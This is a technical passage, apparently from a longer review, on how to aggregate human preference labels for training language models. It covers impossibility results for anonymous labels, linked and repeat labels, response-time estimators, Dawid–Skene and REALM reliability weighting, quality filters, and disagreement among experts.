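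- In World A, 60% of people have a gap of $-1.386$ and choose X 20% of the time. The other 40% have a gap of $+2.944$ and choose X 95% of the time.
- In World B the signs are reversed. Sixty per cent have a gap of $+1.386$ and choose X 80% of the time, while 40% have a gap of $-2.944$ and choose it 5% of the time.

The share of labels for X is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.50$ in World A and $0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.50$ in World B. But the average gap is

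$$0.6 \times (-1.386) + 0.4 \times 2.944 = +0.346$$

in World A and $-0.346$ in World B. If every label comes from a new person, the data from both worlds look like flips of a fair coin. A training method that concludes from them that X has the higher average is wrong in World B, and one that concludes Y is wrong in World A. Choosing at random doesn't help either. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that when two worlds produce the same anonymous labels, any test must fail at least half the time in one of them.

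The labels also don't show which answer most people prefer. In World A, 60% of people lean towards Y, and in World B, 60% lean towards X, but the labels are tied in both. A defender of equal votes could fairly reply that the aim was never to measure strength of feeling, if the votes that matter are the labels themselves, errors included. But if the aim is to follow the majority of annotators' settled preferences, anonymous labels may not show which answer that majority prefers.

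Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version for people who always choose the answer they value more. Any method that learns from anonymous comparisons gets the average ranking wrong for some population. Shirali and colleagues extend this to noisy choices in their Proposition 5.1. If there are at least two answers and at least two types of annotator, and choice probabilities vary continuously with reward gaps, no method can do even slightly better than chance at learning the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels.

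One of their proofs starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by 100, and adds indifferent people until the original group makes up 1% of the total. The average rewards don't change, but 99% of the labels are now coin flips, so no answer can be preferred to another in more than 50.5% of comparisons. With a multiplier of a million, the labels are almost pure noise whatever the original ranking was. A method that worked for every population would therefore have to recover every possible ranking from nearly identical labels.

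The proof requires a few people with enormous reward gaps. Anonymous labels are much more informative when those gaps are limited. If nobody's gap exceeds 3 in either direction, an answer that wins more than about 56% of the labels against another must also have the higher average reward. In the most misleading case, roughly 70% of people mildly favour the winner and 30% strongly oppose it. If gaps can reach 7, at which a person makes the same choice 999 times in 1,000, the threshold rises to about 69%. The impossibility result therefore matters most on close questions and on questions where a minority has a great deal at stake, as with the Pell Grant.

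In principle, pooled training can reproduce the plain average of people's preferences if the developer uses the question-by-question weights that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse. In World A, the labels of the 40% who favour X would have to count for about 51% of the total. To set that weight, the developer must already know who these people are and how strongly they feel.

A developer who must give all annotators equal weight can still change how often each question comes up, but this doesn't change how annotators split on each question. The trained model therefore stays the same when one set of preferences fits every split exactly. Otherwise, as in the three-answer example, changing the mix of questions can shift the model, but not reliably towards the average.

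### What a second and third label from the same person add

Linking labels to annotators recovers some of the information missing from anonymous labels. Suppose each annotator answers the same question several times, and each answer is drawn independently from that person's own probabilities.

| | World A | World B | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward gap | +0.346 | −0.346 | 0 |
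| One label: chooses X | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two labels: both the same | 77% | 77% | 50% |
| Three labels: X every time | 34.8% | 30.7% | 12.5% |
| Three labels: X twice, Y once | 11.2% | 23.3% | 37.5% |

With two labels per person, a developer can see that both worlds contain people with firm views, but can't distinguish World A from World B, because the chances of XX, XY, YX and YY are the same in both. With three, the developer can distinguish them. One label per person gives the average of people's chances of choosing X. Two also give the spread of those chances, and three also give the skew, which shows whether the more extreme people are on X's side or Y's. If the developer knows that there are exactly two types of people, three labels per person are enough to work out the size and preferences of each type. More types require more labels, and if the number of types is unlimited, no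 fixed number of labels per person determines the average reward.

Saravanan and colleagues turn the comparison of one label with two into a measure of lasting disagreement. Let $m$ be a person's chance of choosing X minus their chance of choosing Y, let $\mu$ be the mean of $m$ over people, and let $\tau$ be its variance. Labels from two different people differ with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$, while two labels from one person differ with probability $(1-\mathbb{E}[m^2])/2$. Subtracting,

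$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m^2]-\mu^2}{2} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

If people contradict one another no more often than they contradict themselves, the disagreement is all momentary noise. In Worlds A and B, two labels from different people conflict 50% of the time, and two from the same person conflict 23% of the time. This 27-point gap gives a $\tau$ of 0.54, on a scale where 1 means two equal camps whose members never contradict themselves.

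Anonymous labels barely constrain $\tau$. If 70% of the labels favour X, then $\mu$ is 0.4, and Saravanan and colleagues' formula allows any value of $\tau$ from 0 to 0.84. It also allows up to 60% of annotators' reactions to be something other than a preference, such as a tie or an objection to both answers, which the form makes annotators record as a choice. A "no preference" button, unlike repeat labels, shows how common such reactions are.

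These differences affect what a developer should do. Momentary noise calls for averaging, lasting disagreement may call for different models for different people, and frequent abstentions suggest that the question needs rewriting. Saravanan and colleagues simulated all three situations so that their anonymous labels matched. A rule that used only those labels chose the right response about as often as chance, and only a rule that used both repeat labels and abstentions reliably identified all three situations.

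However, repeats require a lot of extra labeling. For the margins in that simulation, the formal guarantee in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* requires about 9,000 repeated pairs on a single question for a 95% chance of being right. This is a worst-case bound, and the simulation worked with at most 64 pairs per question, but many questions in a training set get only one label. Real annotators also remember their earlier answers, and someone who repeats an answer to be consistent looks more decided than they are, which inflates $\tau$.

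Shirali and colleagues avoid asking anyone the same question twice. They start from the reason pooled training misses the average. If half of people have a gap of $+6$ and half have $-2$, the average gap is 2, which on its own would imply an 88% share for X. The real share is 56%, because people at $+6$ are already nearly certain to choose X and the extra strength of their preference adds almost nothing. For gaps $\Delta$ with mean $\bar\Delta$ and variance $V$, a better approximation to the share is

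$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

Pooled training in effect keeps only the first term. Adding the second requires $V$, and Proposition 5.2 of Shirali and colleagues shows that no method that minimises a sum of penalties, one per label, can estimate $V$ from anonymous labels. Most methods in practical use are of this kind.

Linked labels supply the missing variance. The developer collects pairs of labels in which one person judged two questions, possibly quite different ones, and trains a model to predict the chance that this person makes a given choice on both. It then asks that model about the same question entered twice. If $J$ is the predicted chance of choosing X both times and $P$ is the chance of choosing X once, then

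$$V \approx \frac{J-P^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

The correction uses no other facts about annotators, so it is compatible with anonymity if a ballot means all of one person's labels. The impossibility results therefore count against discarding the record of which labels came from the same person. This is a narrower objection than one against treating annotators alike.

The correction is still an approximation. It uses the spread of preferences but not their skew, so it can't separate World A from World B. Shirali and colleagues tested it in a small artificial setting with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three types of people. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response with a lower average reward than the responses on either side of it. The corrected version favoured the better responses, and came closer to the ideal model when the researchers made the correction stronger than the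 theory recommends.

### Panels in which every type votes

Shirali and colleagues prove that if the developer knows everyone's type and has one person of each type judge every pair of answers, training can find the best model for average reward by learning only from unanimous panels. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that a person chooses X are $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between that person's rewards for X and for the other answer. The odds that a unanimous panel chooses X are the product of its members' odds, so the exponent is the sum of their gaps.

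For example, World A can be represented by a panel of five, three with a gap of $-1.386$ and two with a gap of $+2.944$. All five choose X with probability $0.2^3 \times 0.95^2 = 0.00722$, and all five choose Y with probability $0.8^3 \times 0.05^2 = 0.00128$. The ratio of these probabilities is 5.64, and its logarithm is 1.73. Dividing by five gives 0.346, the correct average gap. But the panel is unanimous less than 1% of the time, so the developer discards more than 99% of the judgments.

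Theorem 6.2 of Shirali and colleagues concerns methods that, like DPO, train the policy directly on the panel's votes. It shows that with more than three annotator types, any such method that is sure to reach the best model given enough data must ignore every panel with a dissenter. To learn from split panels, a developer can either accept an approximation or give up direct training and fit a separate reward model for each type.

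Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They took prompts and answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, and replaced the human labels with labels from three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. They then measured how often the trained model ordered a pair of test answers the same way as the true average reward. A reward model trained on pooled labels did so for 89.6% of pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. With DPO, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

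These gains of 4.3 points are modest, and the test favored the unanimity method. Whenever the simulated panel split, the experimenters drew new votes until it agreed, so they never discarded a pair of answers. Real people with firm views would keep disagreeing no matter how often they were asked. The pooled reward model also did well even though the population was designed to disagree, and the choice between a reward model and DPO made about five times as much difference as the information about types. Shirali and colleagues did not test their linked-label correction on a language model.

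### Recovering disagreement without identifiers

The impossibility results apply to separate choices between two answers, with no limit on how preferences may vary. Several proposals change the data or add assumptions without recording who the annotators are.

One way to detect unrecorded differences between annotators is to ask them for more than a choice between two answers. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that this requires ternary preferences, which compare three answers. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, report a similar result, that pairwise labels can't identify hidden types of annotator and a developer needs rankings of three or more answers. For example, if half of people rank three answers XYZ and half rank them ZYX, every pair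 splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone ranked at random. But only two of the six possible full rankings appear, so the two groups are obvious.

A ranking is in effect a small set of linked labels, since it records several comparisons by one person without needing a code to identify them. Rankings take longer to give than single choices, and inferring types of annotators from them still requires assumptions about how people make mistakes. Chidambaram and colleagues also developed a version of DPO that alternates between guessing which type produced each response and refitting a model for each type. Shirali and colleagues object that this method adds a lot of complexity and isn't guaranteed to find the right types, though they accept that extra assumptions might make types recoverable from anonymous data.

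Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the ordinary labels and change the reward model. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. An answer that some annotators love and others hate should get a wide range. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The method still detected the conflict between the two criteria. In one version, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two were mixed.

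They then used the ranges to guard against jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 20% or 13%, depending on the version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The ranges helped only when the developer chose to avoid contested answers in this way. Without that rule, the two versions scored the harmful answer higher for 31% and 32% of the prompts, which was worse than the ordinary model.

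The method does not overturn the impossibility results. It cannot distinguish a wide range of scores caused by differing values from one caused by human error, because Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately treat both as the same kind of hidden influence. It also assumes that the scores of two answers are independent draws, and one version assumes that each answer's scores follow a bell curve. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) had already shown the risk of relying on such assumptions. A reward model recovers an annotator's preferences if it assumes the right account of how that person chooses, but the wrong account can produce a badly tuned model.

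*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct answer to the problem of Worlds A and B, which is to record how long each choice takes. It uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. In this model, noisy evidence for one answer or the other builds up in a person's mind, drifting at a speed $v$ equal to the difference in value between the answers, until it reaches a threshold $b$ on one side. Stronger preferences therefore lead to faster decisions. If response times are ignored, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, and the person chooses the answer they like better with probability $\sigma(2bv)$.

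In World A, the people who favour X feel more strongly, so labels for X would take about a fifth less time on average than labels for Y. In World B, labels for Y would be the quick ones. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight $w_b(t)$ for a response that takes time $t$, and estimate the average difference in value as

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_b(t_i),$$

where $z_i$ is $1$ for a choice of X and $-1$ for a choice of Y. If the model of decisions is right, this estimate is correct on average however preferences vary, even when nobody gives more than one label. They also show how to estimate $b$ from the response times themselves, relying mainly on the fastest ones. In simulations and on data from an experiment in which people chose between sooner and later rewards, the method did as well as one that knew $b$ in advance. An estimate from choices alone stopped improving at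 a fixed error, however much data it had.

The method depends on all annotators having the same threshold. A careful reader who waits for more evidence before choosing is slower and more consistent, and the formula would wrongly treat the slowness as a weak preference. Response times also include the time people spend reading the options. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to allow for this, but reading may take up most of the response time when the options are two long chatbot answers. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can try the method on the labels developers already have. Checking directly whether annotators share a threshold means following the same people over many choices, which again requires linked labels.

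## The case for weighting annotators by reliability and expertise

Many questions given to annotators have a right answer, such as whether a dose of paracetamol is safe for a small child or whether a piece of code sorts a list. On these questions a developer wants correct labels, and counting annotators equally is worthwhile only if it produces them. Some annotators are right more often than others, so a rule that identifies the more accurate ones and gives them more weight should make fewer mistakes.

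### The best weights for people with a shared goal

The oldest mathematical result on the subject supports plain counting. The French mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* gives a modern statement. Voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, greater than one half, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely. For an odd number $N$ of voters, the chance that the majority is right is

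$$P_N = \sum_{h=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{h}\,p^h(1-p)^{N-h},$$

which rises towards 1 as $N$ grows. If $p$ is 0.6, one voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Below one half, extra voters do harm. With $p$ at 0.4, a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

Real annotators are not equally good. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best rule for people with "identical objectives" but different abilities. Suppose annotator $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, errors are independent, and neither answer is more likely beforehand. The rule that is right most often is then a weighted majority with weights

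$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The formula comes from multiplying odds. The first answer starts with even odds of being correct. A vote for it from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies those odds by 9, because that vote is nine times as likely if the first answer is correct as if it is wrong. A vote against it from someone who is right 60% of the time divides them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns these steps into a sum, and the first answer is more likely to be correct whenever the sum is positive.

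| Chance of being right | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight | −2.20 | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

Take one expert who is right 90% of the time and four other annotators who are right 60% of the time. The expert's weight is 2.20 and the others' weights add up to 1.62, so the expert decides every question and the group is right 90% of the time. Under simple majority, the group is right if the expert is right and at least two others are, or if the expert is wrong and at least three others are right:

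$$0.9 \times 0.8208 + 0.1 \times 0.4752 = 0.786.$$

Counting everyone equally therefore more than doubles the error rate, from 10% to 21.4%. It would take six of the weaker annotators, all agreeing, to outweigh the expert.

The best weights can make a group more accurate than either its best member or a simple majority. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group of two experts who are each right 90% of the time and three people who are each right 60% of the time. Following one expert gives 90% accuracy, and a simple majority gives 87.7%. The best weights give 92.7%, because the experts decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when the experts disagree. Shapley and Grofman also point out that the weights need not be exact, since any weights that let the same coalitions win give the same results.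 Here, weights of 3 for each expert and 1 for each of the others work as well as 2.20 and 0.41.

In reward models that give each annotator a reliability number $\beta$, the log-odds that an annotator picks the better answer are $\beta$ times the reward gap between the two answers. The best weight for each annotator's vote on a given comparison is therefore proportional to their $\beta$, so an annotator with a $\beta$ of 3 should count fifteen times as much as one with a $\beta$ of 0.2.

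Shapley and Grofman note that with many voters, simple majority may come close to the best rule. But many preference datasets have only one label or a handful per comparison, so a developer can't rely on a large number of labels to cancel out the errors.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The formula requires each person's accuracy. Berend and Sapir call full knowledge of it a very restrictive assumption in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*. A developer can estimate accuracy by mixing in test questions with known answers, but short tests are imprecise. Someone who gets 16 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 58% and 92%, so their best weight could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.4. And if the developer writes an answer key for questions that have no right answer, the test measures agreement with the developer.

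Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to manage without a key. They had patient records in mind, where several clinicians may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the truth. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes software for such models, uses the example of anaesthetists rating patients' health. The method goes back and forth between guessing the answers and grading the people:

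1. Guess the correct answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each person's labels with those guesses to estimate how often, and in what way, that person errs.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more influence to people with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In symbols, let $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ be the chance that annotator $j$ gives label $k$ when the truth is $t$, and let $\pi_t$ be the share of questions whose true answer is $t$. If $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave to question $i$, step 3 gives each possible truth the probability

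$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}},$$

and step 2 sets $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ to the share of annotator $j$'s questions with truth $t$ that got label $k$, counting each question in proportion to $\gamma_{it}$. With two equally common answers and errors that are equally likely either way, step 3 is exactly the log-odds rule.

Suppose the expert and the four weaker annotators label a very large batch. In the first round, the expert agrees with the majority on 79% of questions, and each of the others agrees with it on 70%. This gap is smaller than the real gap in accuracy because the majority is often wrong, but it already shows who is best. Each further round of the procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", widens the gap, and with enough labels the estimates approach the true 90% and 60%.

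The method needs only linked labels, so a developer can use it without recording anyone's degree or country.

In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), much of the gain from modelling annotators' reliability came from identifying those who were usually wrong. The simulation had twelve annotators: five experts, five mediocre ones and two adversaries, who were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, majority vote recovered 87.3% of the true labels, a simple reliability-weighted vote 88.1% and Dawid–Skene 94.4%. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversaries, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 points, and the weighted vote did no better than majority vote. An annotator who is reliably wrong is very informative once the method has identified them, because it can count their votes as evidence against the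 labels they chose.

### Learning weights during training

Dawid–Skene produces cleaned labels, and the developer then trains a model on them. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability and train the language model in a single step. Their method applies to questions with a fixed list of $K$ possible answers. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction $P_\theta$ and a random guess:

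$$P(\text{label} = y) = \beta_i\,P_\theta(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}.$$

Here $\beta_i$ is annotator $i$'s expertise, between 0 and 1. Training fits the model to the annotator's labels when $\beta_i$ is near 1, but the labels have little effect when it is near 0 because the formula treats them as guesses. The method works even when each question has only one label, which rules out majority voting, because the model can learn how to answer from other questions.

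Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on labels from real crowd workers. One dataset asked whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages were personal attacks. They kept only the 150 of its 4,048 workers who agreed least with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed most, which made the differences between annotators much larger than in an ordinary pool. With one label per comment, ordinary training reached 84.7% accuracy and REALM 92.4%. With all the labels, training on majority votes reached 84.9%, training on Dawid–Skene labels 91.6% and REALM 93.5%. On a dataset of emotions labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

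Other tests of REALM used simulated annotators on multiple-choice questions. In the hardest case, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. Averaged over five question sets, the largest model scored 47.1% with ordinary training, 64.4% with REALM and 70.7% when trained on the true answers.

The biggest gain, from 26% to 76%, came on a set of two-option questions about everyday physics. Two annotators were right only 10% of the time, which on two-option questions makes them consistently wrong, although Ghiasvand and colleagues call them near-random. They outnumbered the good annotator, so a model that got everything backwards would have fitted most of the labels. REALM still favoured the good annotator's labels, most likely because the pretrained model could already answer many of the questions correctly. That is a sound basis for weighting annotators on physics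 questions, but on moral or political questions the same mechanism would favour annotators who share the pretrained model's leanings.

REALM estimates expertise worst on questions with two options, and preference labels have two options as well. On the two-option physics questions, it gave the annotator who was right 90% of the time a $\beta$ of only 0.28, compared with 0.81 to 0.99 on the sets with more options. It still ranked the annotators in the correct order.

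*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid–Skene loop directly to preference labels. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates whether the first answer in each pair is better, the second is better, or they tie. It drops the ties and trains on the rest, usually with DPO. It also weights each pair by how much the annotators agree, counting reliable annotators more. In the main version, a three-to-two split among five equally reliable annotators gives a pair a weight of 0.51, and unanimous agreement gives it 0.88.

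The MultiPref dataset contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 real annotators, some of them domain experts. With this data, RGPO raised the win rate of a Llama model trained with DPO from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. A Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard but rose slightly on another benchmark.

It is less clear that the gains came from knowing who the annotators were. RGPO classified 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, so it also trained on fewer contested pairs. A filter that removed the pairs annotators felt least sure about, without estimating anyone's reliability, achieved about half of the improvement on Arena-Hard. RGPO also improved results on most measures on HelpSteer2, a dataset that has no annotator codes. Huang and colleagues instead treated each label's position in the list as if it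 identified an annotator. They found systematic differences between positions, but a position doesn't identify one person whose reliability can be tracked. A fairer test would drop the same number of contested pairs without using annotator codes.

### When a minority view looks like a mistake

All these methods assume, as Nitzan and Paroush's theorem does, that annotators share a goal. Suppose seven careful annotators compare pairs of jokes about religion, one irreverent and one gentle, shown in random order. Neither joke is correct, but five annotators prefer the irreverent one and two prefer the gentle one. Each picks the joke that fits their own taste 90% of the time.

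Dawid–Skene starts by using the majority vote as its guess at each correct answer, and the majority agrees with the five on 93% of the comparisons. Measured against those guesses, the five look 89% accurate and the two dissenters 17%. Further rounds bring the estimates close to 90% and 10%, which give weights of $+2.20$ and $-2.20$. A vote from either dissenter then counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

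The results can be bizarre. If three of the five and both dissenters choose joke A, while the other two choose joke B, A gets five of the seven votes. But the weighted sum for A is $2.20 \times (3 - 2 - 2) = -2.20$, so B wins at odds of nine to one.

Cleaning the labels also removes nearly all of the two dissenters' influence on the training data. The gentle joke wins 33% of comparisons in the raw labels, and a model trained on the pooled labels would learn that share. In the cleaned labels, it wins about 0.3%. The labels don't justify this change, since they would fit equally well if the two were right 90% of the time and the five 10%. The method treats the five as experts and the two as mistaken only because it starts from the majority.

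In a mixed set of questions, the effect is milder but applies to every question. If the two annotators disagree with the five on 30% of questions and are as accurate as anyone on the rest, they look about 66% accurate overall. Their weight falls to 0.66, less than a third of the others', on questions about drug doses and code as well as jokes.

REALM and RGPO differ in how they treat an annotator who consistently disagrees with the others. REALM can't assign negative weights, so it would reduce that annotator's influence to zero, unless the pretrained model happened to agree with them. When RGPO infers which answer is better, it can treat the annotator's vote as evidence for the other answer. Its later agreement weights are never negative, so the disagreement only makes the pair count slightly less in training.

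Quality filters remove genuine annotators with unusual views. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers, people who label without doing the task. In one dataset, 19 of the 123 people who judged the safety of chatbot conversations were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 crowd workers who answered opinion questions about their work were spammers. The filters scored annotators by their labels alone, and the experimenters removed the lowest scorers.

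On the safety data, two filters identified spammers best when they removed only the lowest 2% to 4% of annotators. On the opinion data, no filter did better than removing nobody. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average label moved away from the honest annotators' average, and most filters also narrowed the range of opinion.

The filters treated disagreement with other annotators as a sign of spam, but most spammers labelled much like everyone else. Those who stood out gave unusually fixed answers, such as "No" to everything. If "No" is also the most common answer, such a spammer agrees with others more often than an honest annotator with unusual views does. The 5% threshold is only a rough guide, because Fleisig and colleagues found just two suitable datasets among 22 and the spammer labels may contain errors.

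Defenders of reliability weights can reply that the weights were never meant to settle matters of taste. Ghiasvand and colleagues say that REALM targets differences in accuracy against a reference answer, not differences in perspective. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) draws on an older distinction between random variation and systematic disagreement, and only random variation is a good reason to discount someone. A developer can use accuracy on factual test questions to catch people who don't read what they are rating, as Fleisig and colleagues suggest, and can also check how long each person took. This assumes that someone who is careful about facts is also careful when rating jokes. That seems reasonable, and it is much safer than assuming that the majority's sense of humour is correct.

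*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree with one another before training. In the joke example, the developer could then estimate reliability separately within each group, and the two dissenters would look 90% accurate. But with only two people in a group, the developer can't tell which of them made a mistake when they disagree.

### Weighting people by their consistency

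Another way to avoid punishing dissent is to compare annotators with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels don't express any preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently when asked again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether annotators rate the same item similarly at different times and in different wordings. Developers would then exclude or discount answers that change a lot for no apparent reason, while the two people who consistently like gentle jokes would keep their full weight.

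Large inconsistencies within one annotator's ratings are common. The typical PRISM annotator gave ratings at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar pairs they saw, and one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Traits such as demographics and ideology explained little or none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, which counts against using them to estimate reliability.

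Weighting annotators by consistency can still change the balance of opinion. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests an average of 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable answers make harmful requests look safer. Part of the pattern may come from the scale's upper limit, since someone who rates nearly everything above 90 will rarely give two ratings 15 points apart. Favoring such people would make a model stricter even if they hadn't thought more carefully about harm.

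Weighting by consistency would also reward spammers like those in the study by Fleisig and colleagues, because someone who answers "No" to everything is perfectly consistent and would get the highest weight. Consistency is therefore a useful check only alongside some test of whether the person reads the questions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether consistency weights improve the resulting reward model.

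### How far experts agree

Developers can also recruit people with credentials instead of estimating each annotator's reliability. Qualifications are easy to check, and a doctor should be a better judge of drug doses than a random crowd worker. Even a small set of expert labels can be useful. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, cite work in which about 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. With so few examples, any disagreement among the experts has a large effect on the model.

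Jafari and colleagues tested how much experts disagree by having three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same instructions and the same scoring guide, which had eight factors covering safety and quality. Their agreement on these factors, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. A value of 1 means the ratings are identical, and a value near 0 means they don't consistently distinguish one answer from another. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, and agreed most about attention-deficit disorder.

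Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which carelessness doesn't explain well. Interviews suggested the scores differed because one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural background. If one gives an answer 1 and another gives it 5, the average of 3 matches neither professional judgment. With three raters, Dawid–Skene would tend to treat whichever psychiatrist was outnumbered as the unreliable one.

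Jafari and colleagues conclude that adding more annotators can't resolve such disagreement. But three psychiatrists are too few to show how opinion is split across their profession, and a larger panel could at least show whether one approach is common and another rare. A developer would want to know this, even though it wouldn't prove the common approach right.

Other work on emotional support suggests that agreement depends on what experts judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 AI responses for how far they soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed the user's view. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts chose which of several responses modelled on cognitive behavioural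 therapy they preferred, and their agreement was near chance, at most 0.12. Experts may agree fairly well on what a response does but disagree about whether it is the right thing to do. If so, developers would get more useful feedback by asking experts to describe responses than by asking them to choose the best one.

A credential is also weak evidence of how large a person's weight should be. Jafari and colleagues mention a meta-analysis in which clinicians judged suicide risk only marginally better than chance. If a clinician is right 55% of the time on such questions, the log-odds rule gives them a weight of 0.20, less than half the weight of a layperson who is right 60% of the time. The same clinician may deserve a weight of 4 on questions about drug interactions.

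### Shared errors and narrow expertise

The log-odds rule also assumes that annotators' errors are independent, but annotators often make the same mistakes for the same reasons. *Jury Theorems* explains that secret ballots don't solve this. Voters who never speak to one another may still have read the same misleading article or learned the same outdated rule, so their errors are correlated. On a question that misleads most people, adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

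Shared errors are especially damaging when a developer estimates reliability from agreement. Suppose three annotators paste every question into the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, while two others work alone and are right 90% of the time. The three always agree, so they always form the majority. Dawid–Skene estimates that the three are 100% accurate and the other two are 66% accurate, and the final labels are right only 70% of the time.

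Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting such people into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and giving each bloc the log-odds weight for its accuracy. The three copiers become a single voter with a weight of 0.85. The two honest annotators decide whenever they agree, and the chatbot's answer breaks their ties, which raises accuracy to 93.6%. Linking labels to annotators helps a developer find the copiers, because people who use the same source make the same mistakes on test questions.

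Grouping annotators into blocs can improve accuracy even when all annotators are equally good. Shapley and Grofman describe nine voters split evenly into three districts. In each district, one unknown voter is always wrong and the other two are right 90% of the time, so any given voter has a 60% chance of being right. A simple majority of the nine is right 88.6% of the time. Taking the majority in each district, and then the majority of districts, is right 90.5% of the time. The gain comes from knowing whose errors are related, and no district gets extra weight.

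Expertise is also narrow. A programmer who is right 95% of the time about code and 60% about law, and who labels equal numbers of both, has an overall accuracy of 77.5% and a single weight of 1.24. The best weights are 2.94 for code and 0.41 for law, so the single weight gives the programmer less than half the influence they should have on code and about three times what they should have on law. One solution, used in some of the reward models that Liu and colleagues review, is to let reliability vary by topic.

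One version of REALM gives each annotator a separate expertise value for each set of questions. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it with three simulated annotators and three question sets. It beat ordinary training in every case, and the largest gain was from 48.7% to 60.4% accuracy.

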